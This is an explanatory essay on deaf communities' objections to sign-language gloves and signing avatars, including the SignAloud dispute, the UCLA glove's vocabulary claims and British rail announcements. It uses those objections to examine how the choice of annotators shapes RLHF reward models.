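# Why deaf communities rejected sign-language translation technologies, and what this teaches about collecting human preferences for AI

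## Sign languages, deaf communities and how models learn from human preferences

Sign language translation technology is hardware or software meant to convert a sign language into speech or text, or the reverse. Engineers have worked on it since the 1980s. Bragg, Koller and colleagues noted in *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019) that their teams often had no deaf members. Much of the early work drew strong criticism from deaf people. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, a group of hearing and deaf researchers, wrote in their review *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) that its builders showed little understanding of sign languages, had little contact with the people who use them, and often made the problem look trivial. Deaf people have not rejected every tool, and they disagree among themselves about particular ones. But the disputes repeatedly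 raise the question of how a system built to help a group can be based on other people's idea of what the group wants.

Developers of AI models face the same question. They train models partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and those judgments may come from people the answers don't affect.

### Sign languages

Sign languages are natural languages with their own vocabularies and grammars, not gestural versions of the spoken languages around them. There is no universal sign language. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the World Federation of the Deaf counts more than 200 national sign languages and estimates that signing communities include more than 70 million deaf people. Americans and Britons share English, yet American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language are mutually unintelligible (*Toward American Sign Language Processing in the Real World*, 2023).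 Only 78 of 193 countries legally recognize a sign language, according to Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), *Nothing about us without us*.

Sign languages convey some of their grammar through movements of the face, head and torso, which linguists call non-manual markers. In ASL, "Are you ready?" differs from "You are ready" only in the raised eyebrows. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) used pairs like this one to test a leading open model that translates ASL into English. They gave the model a video and two English sentences, one that matched the signing and one altered in a single respect, and measured which one the model rated more probable. The model beat chance on eight of the nine phenomena they tested. The exception was yes/no questions, which it strongly tended to read as statements.

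Sign languages also use space for grammar. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) describes how a signer can assign an absent person to a spot in the air and later point to that spot to refer to them. A verb's direction of movement can then show who is doing what to whom.

Signers also build expressions that no dictionary lists. A classifier is a handshape that stands for a class of things, such as vehicles or flat objects, and the signer moves it to show what the thing does. In an example from Bragg and colleagues, the ASL vehicle handshape means a vehicle swerving uphill when it swerves upward, and a vehicle driving over gravel when it moves straight with a jitter. For names and technical terms that have no established sign, signers can use fingerspelling, which spells out a written word with one hand configuration per letter. *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken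 Languages* (2022) notes that ASL fingerspelling uses one hand and the British system uses two. Established signs, the kind a dictionary can list, may make up less than 60% of signed discourse, according to earlier linguistic work cited by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues.

Sign languages have no widely used written form, so researchers who want to put signing into a computer have often used glosses. A gloss is a written word that labels a sign, so the ASL sign for "ready" becomes READY. A string of glosses leaves out much of the grammar. If it labels only the hand signs, "Are you ready?" and "You are ready" come out the same. Google DeepMind's translation model doesn't use glosses because they lose non-manual markers and spatial constructions, according to *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026). The sensor gloves that earlier engineers built had the same limitation, because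 they read only the hands.

### Deaf communities

Many writers have used "deaf" for the audiological condition and "Deaf" for membership of a signing culture. A newer convention, which Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues follow, uses "deaf" for everyone and keeps the capital mainly in names and quotations. The World Federation of the Deaf and its counterpart for hard-of-hearing people have agreed that nobody should use "hearing-impaired".

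The distinction once marked by the capital letter in "Deaf" still matters, even where writers have dropped the capital. Many deaf signers see themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority, not as people with a defect that needs repair, and they have reason to protect their languages. In 1880 an international congress made up largely of hearing educators declared that schools should teach deaf children in spoken language and not in sign. Oralism, the policy of training deaf pupils to lip-read and speak, then spread widely, with uneven results. Bragg and colleagues cite this history as one reason why software for sign languages is a sensitive subject among deaf people.

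They also treat the suppression of signing as an example of audism, a word the deaf scholar Tom Humphries coined in 1975 for the belief that people who hear, or who behave as hearing people do, are superior. Audism can be a personal attitude, but *Combating Medical Violence Against Deaf, DeafBlind, Blind and Partially Sighted Communities* also finds it in medicine, education and family life, wherever institutions try to bring deaf people closer to a hearing norm. In this wider sense, a well-meaning project can be audist, for instance if its designers assume, without asking deaf people, that speech is what they lack.

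Most deaf people do not learn a sign language from their parents. About 95% of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have hearing parents, who typically know no sign language when they find out that their child is deaf, according to Lillo-Martin, Chen Pichler and Gale (2025), in *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*. Such a child may spend months or years without full access to any language, spoken or signed, which researchers call language deprivation. According to *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health*, fewer than 8% of deaf children regularly have fluent two-way conversations in a natural sign language.

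The harm can last a lifetime. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* (Humphries, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) links a lack of early signing to weaker working memory, executive function and number skills, and to trouble with reading and writing. Deaf children who sign from an early age do not show the same cognitive deficits. Much of this evidence is correlational, and families who sign may differ from other families in other ways. Still, many studies find that the age at which children first have access to a language matters, whether it is spoken or signed.

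One reason so few parents sign is that professionals have often advised against it, believing that a visual language would interfere with speech once a child has a cochlear implant, a surgically placed device that stimulates the hearing nerve. Humphries and colleagues argue that decades of research refute this. They don't object to implants, provided that the child also learns a sign language and the family knows the risks. Spoken-language results vary widely from child to child. In one study that Lillo-Martin and colleagues discuss, about half of the deaf children scored more than one standard deviation below the average for spoken language, compared with an expected 16% or so of the general population. Their own case studies followed three deaf children with implants whose hearing parents were learning ASL. All three children developed well in both languages and had thinking skills normal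 for their age. These cases show that hearing parents can learn enough ASL to help, but the families were motivated and had a deaf ASL tutor, so the results don't establish what would happen in most homes.

For a deaf child who grows up signing, written English is a second language. Cooley and Quinto-Pozos (2026) explain in *Deaf Child Signers' Reading Behaviors* that hearing children learn to read a language they already speak, while children whose first language is ASL have to read in English because ASL has no writing system in general use. Skilled deaf adults who signed early read faster than hearing readers and go back over the text less, with no loss of comprehension. But other deaf people, especially those who experienced language deprivation, find written English difficult. Captions or a typed note may therefore work well for some deaf people but leave others struggling with the details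 of a diagnosis.

A sign language interpreter translates between speech and signing during a conversation, so a deaf patient and a hearing doctor can each use their own language. In school, an interpreter may be the main way a deaf pupil follows the teacher. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues hold that AI is never an adequate replacement for a qualified interpreter in health care, legal interviews or immigration hearings. They are more open to AI for transport announcements and pre-recorded information, as long as deaf experts check the quality. They worry about a two-tier system in which some deaf people get human interpreters and others get machines to save money.

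### How models learn from human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. The model learns little from either stage about which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Qualities such as tact or a suitable level of detail are hard to state as rules, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

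Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks a chatbot how to prepare for a deaf patient's appointment. The model produces output A, which recommends booking a qualified sign language interpreter, and output B, which recommends keeping a pen and paper at the desk. An annotator, someone whose job is to judge model outputs, reads both and picks one. This is called a pairwise comparison. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers most commonly discard that rating and keep only the choice.

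Developers collect many such choices over a wide range of requests. The annotators for the most popular models are now mainly professionals, whom developers often hire through data companies and give detailed written instructions. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, to be on the smaller side.

Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number for each answer instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the last stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores these answers in place of annotators, which makes the method affordable at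 scale but also means that errors in the reward model matter.

One variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. AI systems now supply some of the judgments that people used to make, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. RLHF is only one part of a model's later training, which also includes methods that reward answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

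To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each output a positive strength and takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the share becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives the interpreter answer a score of 2 and the pen-and-paper answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator will choose the interpreter answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a difference of 2 it would be about 88%.

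Training reverses the calculation, estimating unknown scores from known choices. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the interpreter and 1.31 if she picked pen and paper, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the interpreter, the best-fitting gap between the scores is very close to 1. The other 27 affect the size of the gap, but the two scores don't record who they were or why they disagreed.

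The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as 2 and 1, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good. The formula would rank two answers even if both were poor.

The formula reflects the choices that particular people made among the options they were offered. A third answer might have told the receptionist to contact the patient and ask what she prefers. If no annotator ever saw such an answer, the reward model could score it only by extrapolating from comparisons of other answers. The choice of judges matters just as much. Labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, another AI system or an automatic check, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this decision determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If a hundred deaf patients had judged the same two answers, the formula would have fitted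 their choices just as readily, and different choices would have produced different scores.

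## Gloves that claimed to translate sign language

A sign language glove carries sensors that record how the wearer's fingers and hand move. A computer matches the readings to letters or words and displays them as text or speaks them aloud. The linguist and writer Michael Erard dates the idea to the 1980s in *Why Sign-Language Gloves Don't Help Deaf People* (*The Atlantic*, 2017). In 1983 Gary Grimes, an engineer at Bell Labs, patented a glove for entering data into a computer with the handshapes of the manual alphabet. Later in the decade James Kramer and Larry Leifer at Stanford University built a "talking glove" for conversation between deaf and hearing people. Engineers have announced new gloves ever since. Erard traces them to the preoccupations of hearing people rather than the needs of signers.

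### From AcceleGlove to SignAloud

Students built several of the best-known gloves. Ryan Patterson, a teenager from Colorado, won top honors at two science competitions in 2001 for a glove that turned hand movements into text on a screen. Two years later José Hernández-Rebollar, a hearing doctoral student in electrical engineering at George Washington University, demonstrated the AcceleGlove. Sensors in a right-hand glove and two armbands tracked the fingers and the hand's position relative to the body, and software then looked up the word matching the movement.

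The AcceleGlove recognized 173 words, as Lindsay (2003) reported in *The Sound of One-Hand Signing*. It got easy words right more than 95% of the time and hard ones 60–70%. Most ASL signs need two hands, according to CBS News' *Talking Glove Speaks For The Deaf*, so a single glove left out much of the vocabulary. The wearer could fingerspell other words, but slowly. Hernández-Rebollar hoped to finish a two-handed version by 2005.

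In 2012 a team of Ukrainian students presented EnableTalk, another pair of gloves that turned signs into speech. The students were surprised to find no such product on the market, and they said that athletes with hearing loss at their school had confirmed the need for one. Patheos' *EnableTalk Gloves Worn on the Wrong Hand?* quotes them alongside an early critic, Rebecca Rosen of *The Atlantic*, who asked what would happen after the gloves produced speech, since even a skilled lip-reader might not be able to make out the reply.

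A larger dispute followed in 2016. Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, second-year students at the University of Washington, had made SignAloud, a pair of gloves that sent readings of hand position and movement to a computer by Bluetooth. The invention won them a $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize (American Academy of Audiology, *SignAloud Invention*, 2016), and their demonstration video spread widely. In *Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools* (2016), Alex Lu, who is deaf, describes watching hearing friends share the video on Facebook and promise that the gloves would revolutionize deaf people's lives.

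On May 23, 2016, ASL minor director Lance Forshay, ASL lecturer Kristi Winter and linguist Emily M. Bender, all teachers at the same university, sent its news office a six-page open letter. They said they were criticizing the university's publicity, not the two students, whose technology they thought might help people in some other way. Nineteen colleagues endorsed the letter, as did Azodi and Pryor. Azodi had already told NPR that the pair did not mean to impose anything on deaf culture and were now working more closely with ASL users (*Invention Translates Sign Language Into Speech; Deaf Community Unimpressed*, 2016). In the letter he went further, saying that it was not his job to determine what is accessible to deaf people.

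### What the sensors miss

Most gloves combine a few cheap components. A flex sensor runs along a finger, and its electrical resistance changes as the finger bends. An accelerometer measures tilt and changes in speed, and a gyroscope measures rotation. Bodda, Gupta and colleagues (2020) combined all three in a glove they designed at a Samsung research institute and described in *A new architecture for hand-worn Sign language to Speech translator*.

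Software can work out the handshape, palm orientation and some of the movement from these readings. But an ASL sign also has a location and often a facial expression. Forshay and his coauthors gave the example of LATE and NOT-YET, which only the face distinguishes, so a glove would produce the same reading for both. Signers also sometimes let an object stand in for one hand. They might sign CORRECT, normally a two-handed sign, with one hand and a table, and even flawless gloves could not detect the table.

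Glove engineers have also found that signing involves more than the hands. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AI enabled sign language recognition and VR space bidirectional communication*, went through common signs in an ASL guidebook to decide where to put their sensors. Hand movements made up 43% of the motions they counted, and the rest were movements of the elbows, shoulders and facial muscles. They then placed all 15 sensors on the hands and wrists.

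Grammar that uses space is harder still. When a signer points to a spot that stands for an absent person, a system needs to know where the hand is relative to the body and whom the signer assigned to that spot several sentences earlier, and it can't get either from the bend of a finger.

A glove that recognized every sign would still not translate ASL. ASL has its own word order, so a device that outputs one English word per sign produces a string of glosses. The signer has to sign in English order to get readable English. Michael Ratzlaff, a deaf classroom assistant quoted in the Washington letter, made this complaint about SignAloud. Jeremy Quiroga, a deaf artist, ASL teacher and certified interpreter, said he could not understand the signing in the demonstration video until he turned on the captions.

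Many gloves were designed to do less than their publicity suggested. Among the ASL gloves listed in *A Review on Systems-Based Sensory Gloves for Sign Language Recognition*, which covers 2007 to 2017, one recognized four gestures and another eight. Several handled only the alphabet, and one of these left out J and Z, which signers trace in the air. *The Language of Glove* (O'Connor, Fach and colleagues, 2017) describes its device as translating the ASL alphabet into text. But a signer who fingerspells an English word has already spelled it in English, so a glove that reads the letters only transcribes them. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* criticizes the habit of marketing such systems as sign language translation when they recognize only fingerspelling or a few isolated signs.

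### The UCLA glove

In June 2020 the laboratory of Jun Chen, a bioengineer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), described a more refined glove in the journal *Nature Electronics*. Stretchable sensors made of conducting yarn ran along each finger, and a circuit board on the wrist sent their signals to a phone, which spoke about one word per second. The team also stuck sensors between the testers' eyebrows and beside their mouths to capture facial expressions. Four deaf ASL signers repeated each gesture 15 times, according to the engineering school's press release, *Wearable-Tech Glove Translates Sign Language into Speech in Real Time* (UCLA Samueli, 2020). In *A Wearable Sign-to-Speech Translation System*, the team reported a recognition rate of 98.63%, with each result in under a second. The team also counted more than 200 media outlets that had covered the work.

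According to the press release, the glove recognized 660 signs. The campus newspaper wrote of "up to 660 different gestures" (Danesh (2020), in *Glove developed by UCLA researchers translates American Sign Language to speech*), and Inverse's *Sign language glove turns hand movement into words* reported more than 600 types. The number is almost certainly a count of recordings. Wen and colleagues, who work on similar gloves, put the vocabulary at 11 signs: numbers, letters and one word. Eleven signs performed 15 times each by four people make 660 recordings, while 660 different signs would have made 39,600. The press release also lists the whole alphabet and the digits 0 to 9, but these alone would make 36 signs and 2,160 recordings.

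An accuracy of 98.63% is good for a choice among 11 signs, where random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. But in conversation, a signer can produce thousands of signs, as well as names, classifiers and expressions invented on the spot, and software trained on 11 signs lacks a correct label for almost all of them. Larger vocabularies also contain more pairs of signs that are easily confused. Wen and colleagues found that GET and MUST produced very similar signals in a vocabulary of only 50 words.

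Accuracy also depends on whose signing the researchers test. Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *An AI-driven, wearable, conformal ring system* that a model can learn the habits of the people who supplied its training data, and even the exact placement of their sensors, so testing it on the same people inflates its score. Their own device, a set of seven sensor rings, recognized about 88% of signs from a list of 100 ASL words when tested on people who had not contributed training data. Results from four signers, like UCLA's, give little indication of how well a glove would work for a new user.

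Small error rates add up over a sentence. If a system has a 98.63% chance of getting each sign right, and its errors are independent, it will get every sign in a ten-sign sentence right about 87% of the time (0.9863¹⁰). At 88.3% per sign, the figure drops to 29%. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the signs are already separated, whereas in ordinary signing one sign runs into the next.

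Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from words to sentences. Their first model identified whole sentences with 95% accuracy, but it treated each sentence as one long gesture and could not recognize the same words in a new order. A second model improved on this by cutting the signal into words. It averaged 86.67% on new sentences built from words it had already learned, but those sentences still came from a 50-word vocabulary. Chen said that a commercial version of the UCLA glove would need more vocabulary and faster translation.

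### What deaf critics objected to

Forshay and his coauthors objected more to what people learned about ASL from the publicity than to the technical failure. A headline about a glove that translates ASL suggests that signing is English performed with the hands. They called this belief audist because it denies that ASL has its own history and structure. Linguists accepted ASL as a language only after William Stokoe's work with two deaf colleagues in the 1960s. The confusion over the 660 signs supports their objection to the publicity, since few reporters who knew how a sign language works would have mistaken a list of letters and numbers for a translator.

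Critics also complained that the gloves leave most of the work to deaf people. The deaf person has to buy and wear the glove, as the science blog Donders Wonders notes, and then connect it and sign in a way the software can follow, while the hearing person only has to listen. For this reason the Washington letter rejected the inventors' image of a bridge and called the gloves a convenience for hearing people. Lu's title makes the same point, that it is everyone else who needs new communication tools. A deaf writer in The Daily Dot placed SignAloud among the devices that promise access but inconvenience deaf people and rarely work well. The writer compared using them to paying for a film only to be uncomfortable and miss half of it.

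*American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020) compares signing in a glove to wearing a mask when speaking with someone who uses another spoken language. Seven deaf participants in the study's focus group found gloves inaccurate and invasive. The sample was small, and the research team was developing a radar system that would compete with gloves. Still, the participants' complaints match those that deaf writers made independently.

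Speech output also doesn't help the deaf person understand what the hearing person says. *Technology for the Deaf*, in Communications of the ACM, opens with everyday situations that are hard for signers, such as a nurse asking a patient about her symptoms or a fast-food worker asking for an order. A glove might voice the patient's answer, but she would need some other way to understand the question. Engineers can fix this particular fault. Wen and colleagues let the hearing person type replies into a shared virtual space, although the signer then has to read them.

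Critics also said that nobody had asked deaf people what they wanted. This was fair to say of SignAloud's first version, which its inventors built without involving the deaf community, according to the Washington letter, but less fair to say of other gloves. The EnableTalk team had spoken to athletes with hearing loss. The UCLA team worked with four deaf signers and thanked a linguist for advice on how to avoid describing deaf people in terms of a deficit. But when someone tests a finished prototype and can say whether it fits and recognizes her signs, the engineers have already decided to build a glove.

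That same summer, Joseph Hill, who taught in the Department of ASL and Interpreting Education at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), published "Do deaf communities actually want sign language gloves?" (RIT, *Hill publishes article in 'Nature'*, 2020). Julie Hochgesang, a linguist at Gallaudet University who uses ASL, told CNN in remarks that Fox News reprinted that glove inventors overlook how deaf people already live among hearing people. She added that deaf communities are varied and that gloves pigeonhole them.

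The last complaint was about credit. Forshay and his coauthors called it cultural appropriation for hearing students to win a prize and publicity using a minority's language without involving any of its signers. Erard contrasted the scholarships and accolades such students received with the poor legal and medical services available to deaf people, though a $10,000 student prize would not have paid for many interpreters. But gloves can benefit their makers even if no deaf person wears one. The University of California's *A Fully Integrated Stretchable Sensor Arrays for Wearable Sign Language Translation*, a page for prospective licensees, lists robotics and remote control among the UCLA invention's uses. Hernández-Rebollar suggested that a squad commander could use the AcceleGlove to send silent signals to soldiers.

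### The case for the gloves

According to *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* (2023), there are too few interpreters for the millions of deaf and hard-of-hearing people who mainly use a sign language. The inventors were responding to this shortage. Bodda and colleagues argue that technology has to fill the gap because most people cannot understand signing and a sign language is hard to learn. Chen hoped that signers could talk to non-signers without an interpreter. A patient might well prefer to discuss a private matter without a third person in the room.

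Corinne Vinopol, who headed the commercial laboratory where Hernández-Rebollar did much of his work, thought a glove could also help families. She described deaf children of immigrants who learn English and ASL at school while their parents keep speaking Spanish, until the family has no shared language. She wanted the AcceleGlove to translate into Spanish as well as English.

While testing his glove, Hernández-Rebollar met some deaf people who saw no reason to refuse a technology that might improve their lives. Others told him that deafness is simply another way of life and that nobody should use artificial means to overcome it. Andy Lange, then president of the National Association of the Deaf, told CBS News that "some" deaf people hold this view. This objection is weaker against a glove than against a cochlear implant, because someone wearing a glove is still deaf and still signs.

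The shortage of interpreters does not show that a glove can replace one. An interpreter translates in both directions and can ask a signer to clarify, which matters most in places such as hospitals. In Vinopol's example, the glove would translate the child's signing for the parents, but the child would still not understand their spoken reply.

In a shop or on the street, where nobody would book an interpreter, the alternative to a glove is typing. *A glove that speaks volumes* (Dean, 2002) reported that instant messaging had improved communication for deaf people so much that one person called it a "godsend". Messages go both ways, and both people type. The strongest argument for automatic translation is that deaf people who find written English difficult could benefit from signing instead, but this requires a system that understands ASL. In Smithsonian magazine's *Sign Language Translating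 Devices Are Cool. But Are They Useful?*, Christian Vogler of Gallaudet University said that none of the existing devices was even remotely useful to people who sign.

The case for gloves is stronger for other uses. Both Chen and Hernández-Rebollar suggested that their devices could help people learn ASL. The hearing learner could then wear the glove instead of the deaf signer. A glove might also suit someone who hears well but signs because she cannot speak, since she would understand the spoken reply.

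### What a perfect glove would leave unsolved

Even a glove that read the hands without error would confuse LATE with NOT-YET. A device that also read the face and torso and turned ASL into fluent English would answer the linguistic objection. If it also captioned the hearing person's replies, it would serve both sides of the conversation.

If the gloves worked well, the objection about burden would weaken but not disappear. People put up with glasses and hearing aids when these help enough, and some signers would presumably accept a glove on the same terms. Much would depend on who paid for it and whether the wearer could refuse it. If a hospital offered the glove in place of an interpreter, a deaf patient could lose an option she preferred. One respondent in the global survey by Atwell and colleagues feared that translation tools would make hearing people less willing to accommodate deaf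 people, and a device that worked well could make that more likely. Accuracy would make no difference to the complaints about credit or consultation, since a team could build a perfect glove without asking any deaf person whether to build it.

Engineers are still making these devices. A glove system described in *3D‐Printed Ion‐Conductive Hydrogels with Tunable Mechanical–Electrical Properties for Multimodal Sign Language Recognition* recognizes 24 Chinese signs and plays them as speech through a phone. Park and colleagues designed their rings partly because gloves are uncomfortable and fit different hands badly. The rings leave the fingers freer to move, but the signer still has to wear them, and they record nothing from the face.

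## Signing avatars in public services

A signing avatar is an animated or AI-generated figure that produces signing from text or speech. It translates in the opposite direction to a glove, and deaf people don't have to wear anything to use it. But as with the glove, they rarely choose it. A railway company, broadcaster or government department buys the avatar and decides where it will appear, and much of the dispute is about how these organisations make that decision.

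The idea of signing avatars is older than current AI. In *Can avatars ever replace real human signers*, written for a deaf news site, Everitt (2014) looked back on 15 years of projects funded by the European Union and universities, including Tessa, Guido and eSign. She thought the technology was not ready and that its backers dreamed of signed television without a live interpreter in the studio.

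### How an avatar is driven

An avatar system has to translate a sentence and then display it in sign. In older systems, a person or a program first turns the text into an intermediate form, such as glosses or a code for the shape, place and movement of each sign. Animation software then animates the avatar from this form.

In *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status*, Quandt, Willis and colleagues (2022) built one avatar from coded descriptions of signs and another by motion capture. For the coded avatar, a native signer described each sign in a computer version of the Hamburg Notation System, a set of symbols for the physical form of signs. For the motion-capture avatar, the same woman signed in front of 16 cameras with markers on her body and hands, while a camera on her head recorded her face. Motion capture looks more human, with more natural hand movements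 and a more expressive face, but it takes a lot of time and money to process, and coding is cheaper.

Newer systems learn from videos of people signing. They estimate the position of the signer's body, learn how poses follow one another, and generate realistic new video of a person signing.

A realistic avatar can still sign a bad translation. Chinese companies generally convert text into a written transcription and then into gestures, according to Sixth Tone's *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025), an article by a deaf university professor. This saves money but treats a sign language as one sign after another, although a signer can express "a person walks into a room" in one action. When the professor's team tested the main Chinese avatars, they did well on sentences with similar word orders in the signed and spoken languages. They struggled with sentences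 that depend on space or on showing several things at once, even ones as simple as "fish are swimming in water".

### Avatars on Chinese television

During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, several major Chinese channels used avatars to sign their live broadcasts. The country's broadcasting regulator had proposed the technology two years earlier, partly because of a shortage of interpreters.

The professor's team transcribed the avatars' signing, translated it back into Chinese and compared it with the original audio. A significant amount of key information was missing or changed. The handshapes, positions and movements differed from everyday signing, and the facial expressions and mouth movements were worse. Deaf viewers told the team that they generally couldn't understand the avatars. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common these failures were, but back-translation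 tests whether the avatars conveyed the message, which asking viewers if they liked them would not.

The avatars were most popular with people outside the deaf community. The media and online commentators praised them as technology that benefits society, though most admirers presumably could not tell whether the signing made sense. Many deaf people and interpreters were skeptical or opposed.

The professor had also advised a large technology company on an avatar. The developers welcomed having a university expert but did not fully accept the warning that their product would disappoint users. The article criticizes the software industry's habit of releasing a faulty first version and improving it with feedback. Deaf viewers who are shown incomprehensible signing in the meantime may feel like guinea pigs and lose faith in later versions.

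### Announcements on British railways

Station announcements are an easier task. In *Automatic Transport Announcements in Sign Language* (2023), the British company Signapse explains that it starts with a database of every possible announcement and matching clips of recorded signing. Translators choose which clips make up each announcement, and AI blends them into a continuous video. If a train to Leeds moves from platform 4 to platform 6, the station's data feed reports the change and the software puts in the clip for platform 6. The software doesn't have to translate an unfamiliar sentence, because people have already worked out the British Sign Language (BSL) grammar.

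Zero Project's *AI-driven photorealistic sign language translation for public communication* reports that the system provided information for 2,579 stations by June 2025 and credits it with "impacting 100 million passengers". That figure must include a great many people who don't sign. Signapse's own *Real-time BSL and ASL Translation for Live Events* estimates that 87,000 deaf people in the UK mainly use BSL.

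Some operators involved deaf organizations or tested the screens first. LNER worked with the Doncaster Deaf Trust on signed departure boards, as Railway Gazette reported. Northern tested signed announcements on trains between York, Leeds and Manchester, and decided to extend them after customers responded positively (RailUK's *Northern to introduce British Sign Language announcements on all of its trains*). The British Deaf Association (2025), which represents the country's deaf signers, wrote that this kind of translation "appears to work effectively" in narrow domains such as station displays. This cautious judgment doesn't measure how much passengers understood, but it comes from an organization with no stake in the product.

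The railways are now planning a single national system. The Rail Delivery Group invited bids for a contract worth an estimated £900,000 before tax, starting in October 2026 and running for three years, with a possible extension. It wants real-time signed information on station screens, on trains, and in apps and other digital channels. The operator c2c has also launched a live service with human interpreters for deaf passengers, according to DFTO's *World Hearing Day 2026* (2026).

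Signing avatars on station screens don't replace interpreters, because platforms had none before, and passengers can check the signing against the written departure board. Using avatars in an emergency is harder to justify. Signapse said in 2023 that it was extending its announcements to cover emergencies and disruption as they happened, a use that deaf organizations had already warned about.

### The 2018 statement

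In March 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) issued a joint statement on signing avatars with the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI). WFD and WASLI (2018) were concerned about how public authorities were deciding where and when to use avatars. They acknowledged great improvements in the avatars' appearance and a "real potential for wider use", although writers often cite the statement as a rejection of the technology.

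They cautioned against replacing human signers with avatars because of the difference in linguistic quality. They were particularly concerned about information that is "live, complex or of significant importance to the lives of deaf citizens". Their examples were news broadcasts, public emergency announcements and political announcements.

They gave four reasons why an avatar could not interpret accurately in real time. Many words have no direct equivalent in sign. Human interpreters prepare for an assignment and consider their audience, which a machine would not do. Sign language dictionaries did not include all the signs and their regional variants. Avatars also could only translate speech into signing, not signing into speech. The statement describes what was possible at the time, and engineers may eventually overcome all four limitations.

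WFD and WASLI accepted avatars for pre-recorded, static customer information, such as where to check in or queue at a hotel or railway station. Deaf people must have advised on whether the signed sentences are appropriate, and the use must not require interaction or live signing. For sign language work in general, the two organizations called for deaf native signers and the WFD's member associations to lead, rather than only advise.

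The British announcements are close to the use the organizations allowed. The clips are pre-recorded, but the software assembles them live from changing data. If deaf translators have approved every combination, a new platform number seems a minor departure from the conditions. An evacuation order would be a clear departure, even if the software built it from approved clips, because the organizations listed public emergency announcements among their concerns.

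### De Meulder on "good enough" technology

Three years later, Maartje De Meulder, a deaf scholar who studies sign languages and interpreting, raised different objections in *Is "good enough" good enough* (2021). She expected engineers to fix the technical faults, so she asked instead who develops avatars, who judges them and whether deaf people had asked for them. People already use automatic captions and Google Translate despite the errors. But a tool that someone can tolerate in a coffee shop may not be good enough in a frightening medical appointment, where a deaf patient has to keep watching.

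De Meulder also objected that developers tend to measure avatars against human interpreters, although interpreters are not the people who will rely on the avatars. She called interpreting services a "Band-Aid solution" that cannot reach everyone and mostly benefits deaf people who know how to work with interpreters. Some developers also train their systems on footage of interpreters, because it is easy to find online and comes with matching speech. Deaf people often have to adapt their signing so that interpreters understand it, and an avatar trained on interpreters could add to that pressure.

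De Meulder's criticism of user testing applies to preference elicitation more widely. The European project Content4All showed people a signed weather forecast and asked which words they had understood, where the clouds were going and how sure they were of their answers. It told them to judge the signing and not the avatar's looks, though viewers may not be able to separate the two. De Meulder pointed out that deaf people have spent their lives making sense of signing that varies widely in quality. They may treat an avatar as one more odd style to get used to, or say they understood because they feel they should appreciate something made for them. A good score may therefore reflect the viewer's effort or politeness more than the quality of the signing.

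De Meulder did not want developers to give up on avatars. She saw reasonable uses in hotels, airports and stations, and in private conversations where a deaf person would rather not have an interpreter present. She criticized a Dutch project for starting with health care, which she said WFD and WASLI had ruled out. Their statement doesn't mention medicine, though a diagnosis is clearly important to a patient's life. But she also advised deaf organizations not to treat all medical uses alike, and to plan for the day when avatars work well.

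### Linguistic rights and the fear of replacement

By 2025, De Meulder was more worried about what would happen once institutions considered the technology good enough. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) begins with a deaf acquaintance who was fed up with interpreting services because of the logistics, the audism and the loss of privacy. This person hoped that AI "might finally free us from this system", but expected a backlash if anyone said so in public. Other deaf people had told De Meulder much the same.

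Their wish is understandable, because working with an interpreter can mean briefing her beforehand, watching her constantly and managing her insecurities, which De Meulder calls access labor. A machine is available at any hour and requires none of this work. But the people best placed to benefit from this freedom are those who read and write well and can afford reliable technology. If an authority sees them managing with AI and cuts its interpreting budget, other deaf people lose the interpreters they depend on. De Meulder therefore treats access as a collective matter that one user's preferences cannot settle.

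She uses the term "slippery slope rights" for measures that deaf people first reject as inadequate and that institutions later treat as normal. She cites remote human interpreting in hospitals, which health care providers now accept in some situations despite deaf people's objections. One precedent doesn't prove that avatars will follow the same course. She also reports anecdotal evidence that some European countries steer young deaf adults toward automatic captions when their allotted interpreting hours run out. Developers, she notes, justify avatars for live television by citing a shortage of interpreters and the European Accessibility Act, which took effect in June 2025 and requires broadcasters to make their services accessible.

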